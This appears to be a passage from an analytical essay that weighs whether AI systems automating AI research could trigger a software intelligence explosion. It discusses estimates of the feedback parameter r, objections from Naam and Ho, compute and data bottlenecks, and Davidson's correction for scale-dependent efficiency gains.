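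Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose and the data come from past AI development, not the current kind.

The rate of efficiency progress is the most important unknown. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Disagreement about past progress therefore leads to different forecasts. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would put r at about 2.7, while counting only improvements that help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be 9% a year, would put it at 0.1.

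### Naam's objection

Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which is below every range in the table. He expects AI to improve very quickly and to do more of its own research, but with diminishing returns that prevent runaway growth. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be underestimating it too.

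Naam and the others may differ partly because they measure different things. The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research, whereas in today's companies people are still part of the feedback loop. A loop that is weak now can strengthen as AI takes over more of the tasks, which is why Tadepalli looks at how fast the automated share is growing.

The difference between tests and real research is also a weaker objection than it seems. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if real tasks stay 16 times harder and the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, agents would reach a given level in real research about 17 months later than in the tests. Naam's point would be decisive only if the gap widened, for example because judgement improves more slowly than the skills that tests measure. OpenAI's October figures suggest that agents are also getting better at the longer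 tasks, but the figures don't show how the gap is changing.

### Diminishing returns

The value of r already includes diminishing returns, but only if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. The speedrun also had a backlog of easy improvements, and progress slowed sharply once contestants had applied them. If much of the recent speed-up came from agents working through known ideas, r would look high for a year or two and then fall.

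METR's staff looked for such a slowdown at Anthropic and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But they weren't confident in this view, because it had changed several times as they learned more. The analysis behind it is redacted.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as time to think. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and he says it doesn't describe whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

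Extra labour can replace experiments more easily when the elasticity of substitution between the two is higher. The table shows how research output changes as labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed, with labour and compute starting at equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 100× the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
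| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, fixed compute limits what automated researchers can achieve, whatever the value of r. According to Tadepalli, published estimates for AI research range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution, so the data barely narrow the range of plausible values.

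Even with an elasticity of exactly 1, research input would grow only with the square root of AI labour, so r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. None of the central estimates in the earlier table reaches 2. The estimates might also be too high, because some count only staff as research input. If compute for experiments had grown threefold a year and deserved equal weight, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall to 0.94.

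This limit already seems to matter inside AI companies. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute, which faster engineering doesn't supply. METR later found a 1.6-fold gain from AI, larger than the essay's estimate for overall progress, but at a company whose compute was still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but that doesn't show the speed-up would survive if compute stopped growing.

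However, better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model to a given standard takes a third of the compute, the same chips can run three times as many experiments at that standard. AI systems could also plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones sooner. How much this helps depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release, a fixed stock of chips allows only a few tests a year, however well those tests are chosen.

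Running AI agents that do research also takes chips. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When chips are scarce, a company has to divide them between the agents that think of experiments and the experiments themselves. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

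### Time, data and work that has to wait

An agent can't use an improved version of itself until that version finishes training. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four a year.

Developers could shorten training by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. If software became ten times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as its last one in a tenth of the time, or a much better one in the usual time. It could also split the gain, training for about a third of the time with about three times the effective compute. Training time therefore slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. Some improvements, such as better tools for agents, need no new training run.

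Data could be a tighter limit, since Patel and Han found that better data helped more than better training recipes. AI can produce more good data where a computer can check the answers. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in such fields, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, because machines can generate and check unlimited examples without waiting for people or the physical world. Much of AI research can also be checked this way. For example, a program can measure whether a change made training faster. It is harder for a program to measure whether a research direction was worth choosing, which is where Claude is still weakest.

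Finally, some research can't be done in parallel. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, but not for steps that have to happen in order. If the next experiment depends on the result of one that takes a week, a thousand extra agents can't start it sooner. They can prepare for every likely result, which wastes most of their work but may still save time. Agents can also think faster than people, which speeds up the steps between experiments more than adding copies does.

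These delays may help explain why Anthropic's staff felt 12 times as productive while AI made the company's progress perhaps 1.6 times as fast. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that staff overestimated their productivity, given how badly developers judged their own speed in METR's first trial.

### Do larger training runs inflate r?

The experiments on scale dependence are another reason to doubt estimates of r. If part of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs, that part would disappear once AI did the research with a fixed stock of chips, and an r calculated from past data would be too high.

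Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument and asks how large the error is. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, which uses newer algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company would naturally report an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

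For an explosion with fixed compute, the gain that matters is the gain at the old scale. To measure it, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, then work out how much compute the old algorithms would need to match that model. In the example, they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5.

To get r, we divide the natural logarithm of each gain by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff. The logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.20, so r is 1.4. For 2.5, r is 1.07. The correction therefore lowers r by a modest amount, about a quarter, but in this example that is enough to turn a clear explosion into a borderline one.

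Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between the discovery of an innovation and its measurement. Once an innovation is part of the baseline, any later increase in its gains from scale no longer counts as progress. If the innovations in his example arrived evenly over the year, the company measured them every quarter, and the gains grew as a power of compute, the overstatement would fall from about 33% to about 7%.

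This answers the objection for a company's own figures, if Davidson has guessed correctly how companies calculate them. The objection still applies to values of r estimated from long public records. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with a design from before 2017, and most of the gain they measured against that baseline came from larger training runs.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees compute as a strong limit on software progress. Davidson's correction concerns how much credit past innovations deserve, and even if it is small, Ho could still be right about the future. Researchers might need ever larger experiments to find the next innovation or to notice that it works. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips would keep finding improvements that help at the current scale but miss the rest.

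Companies already have the data to narrow this disagreement, and Davidson asks them to publish it. His example, training new algorithms at the previous year's scale, would be the most useful test.
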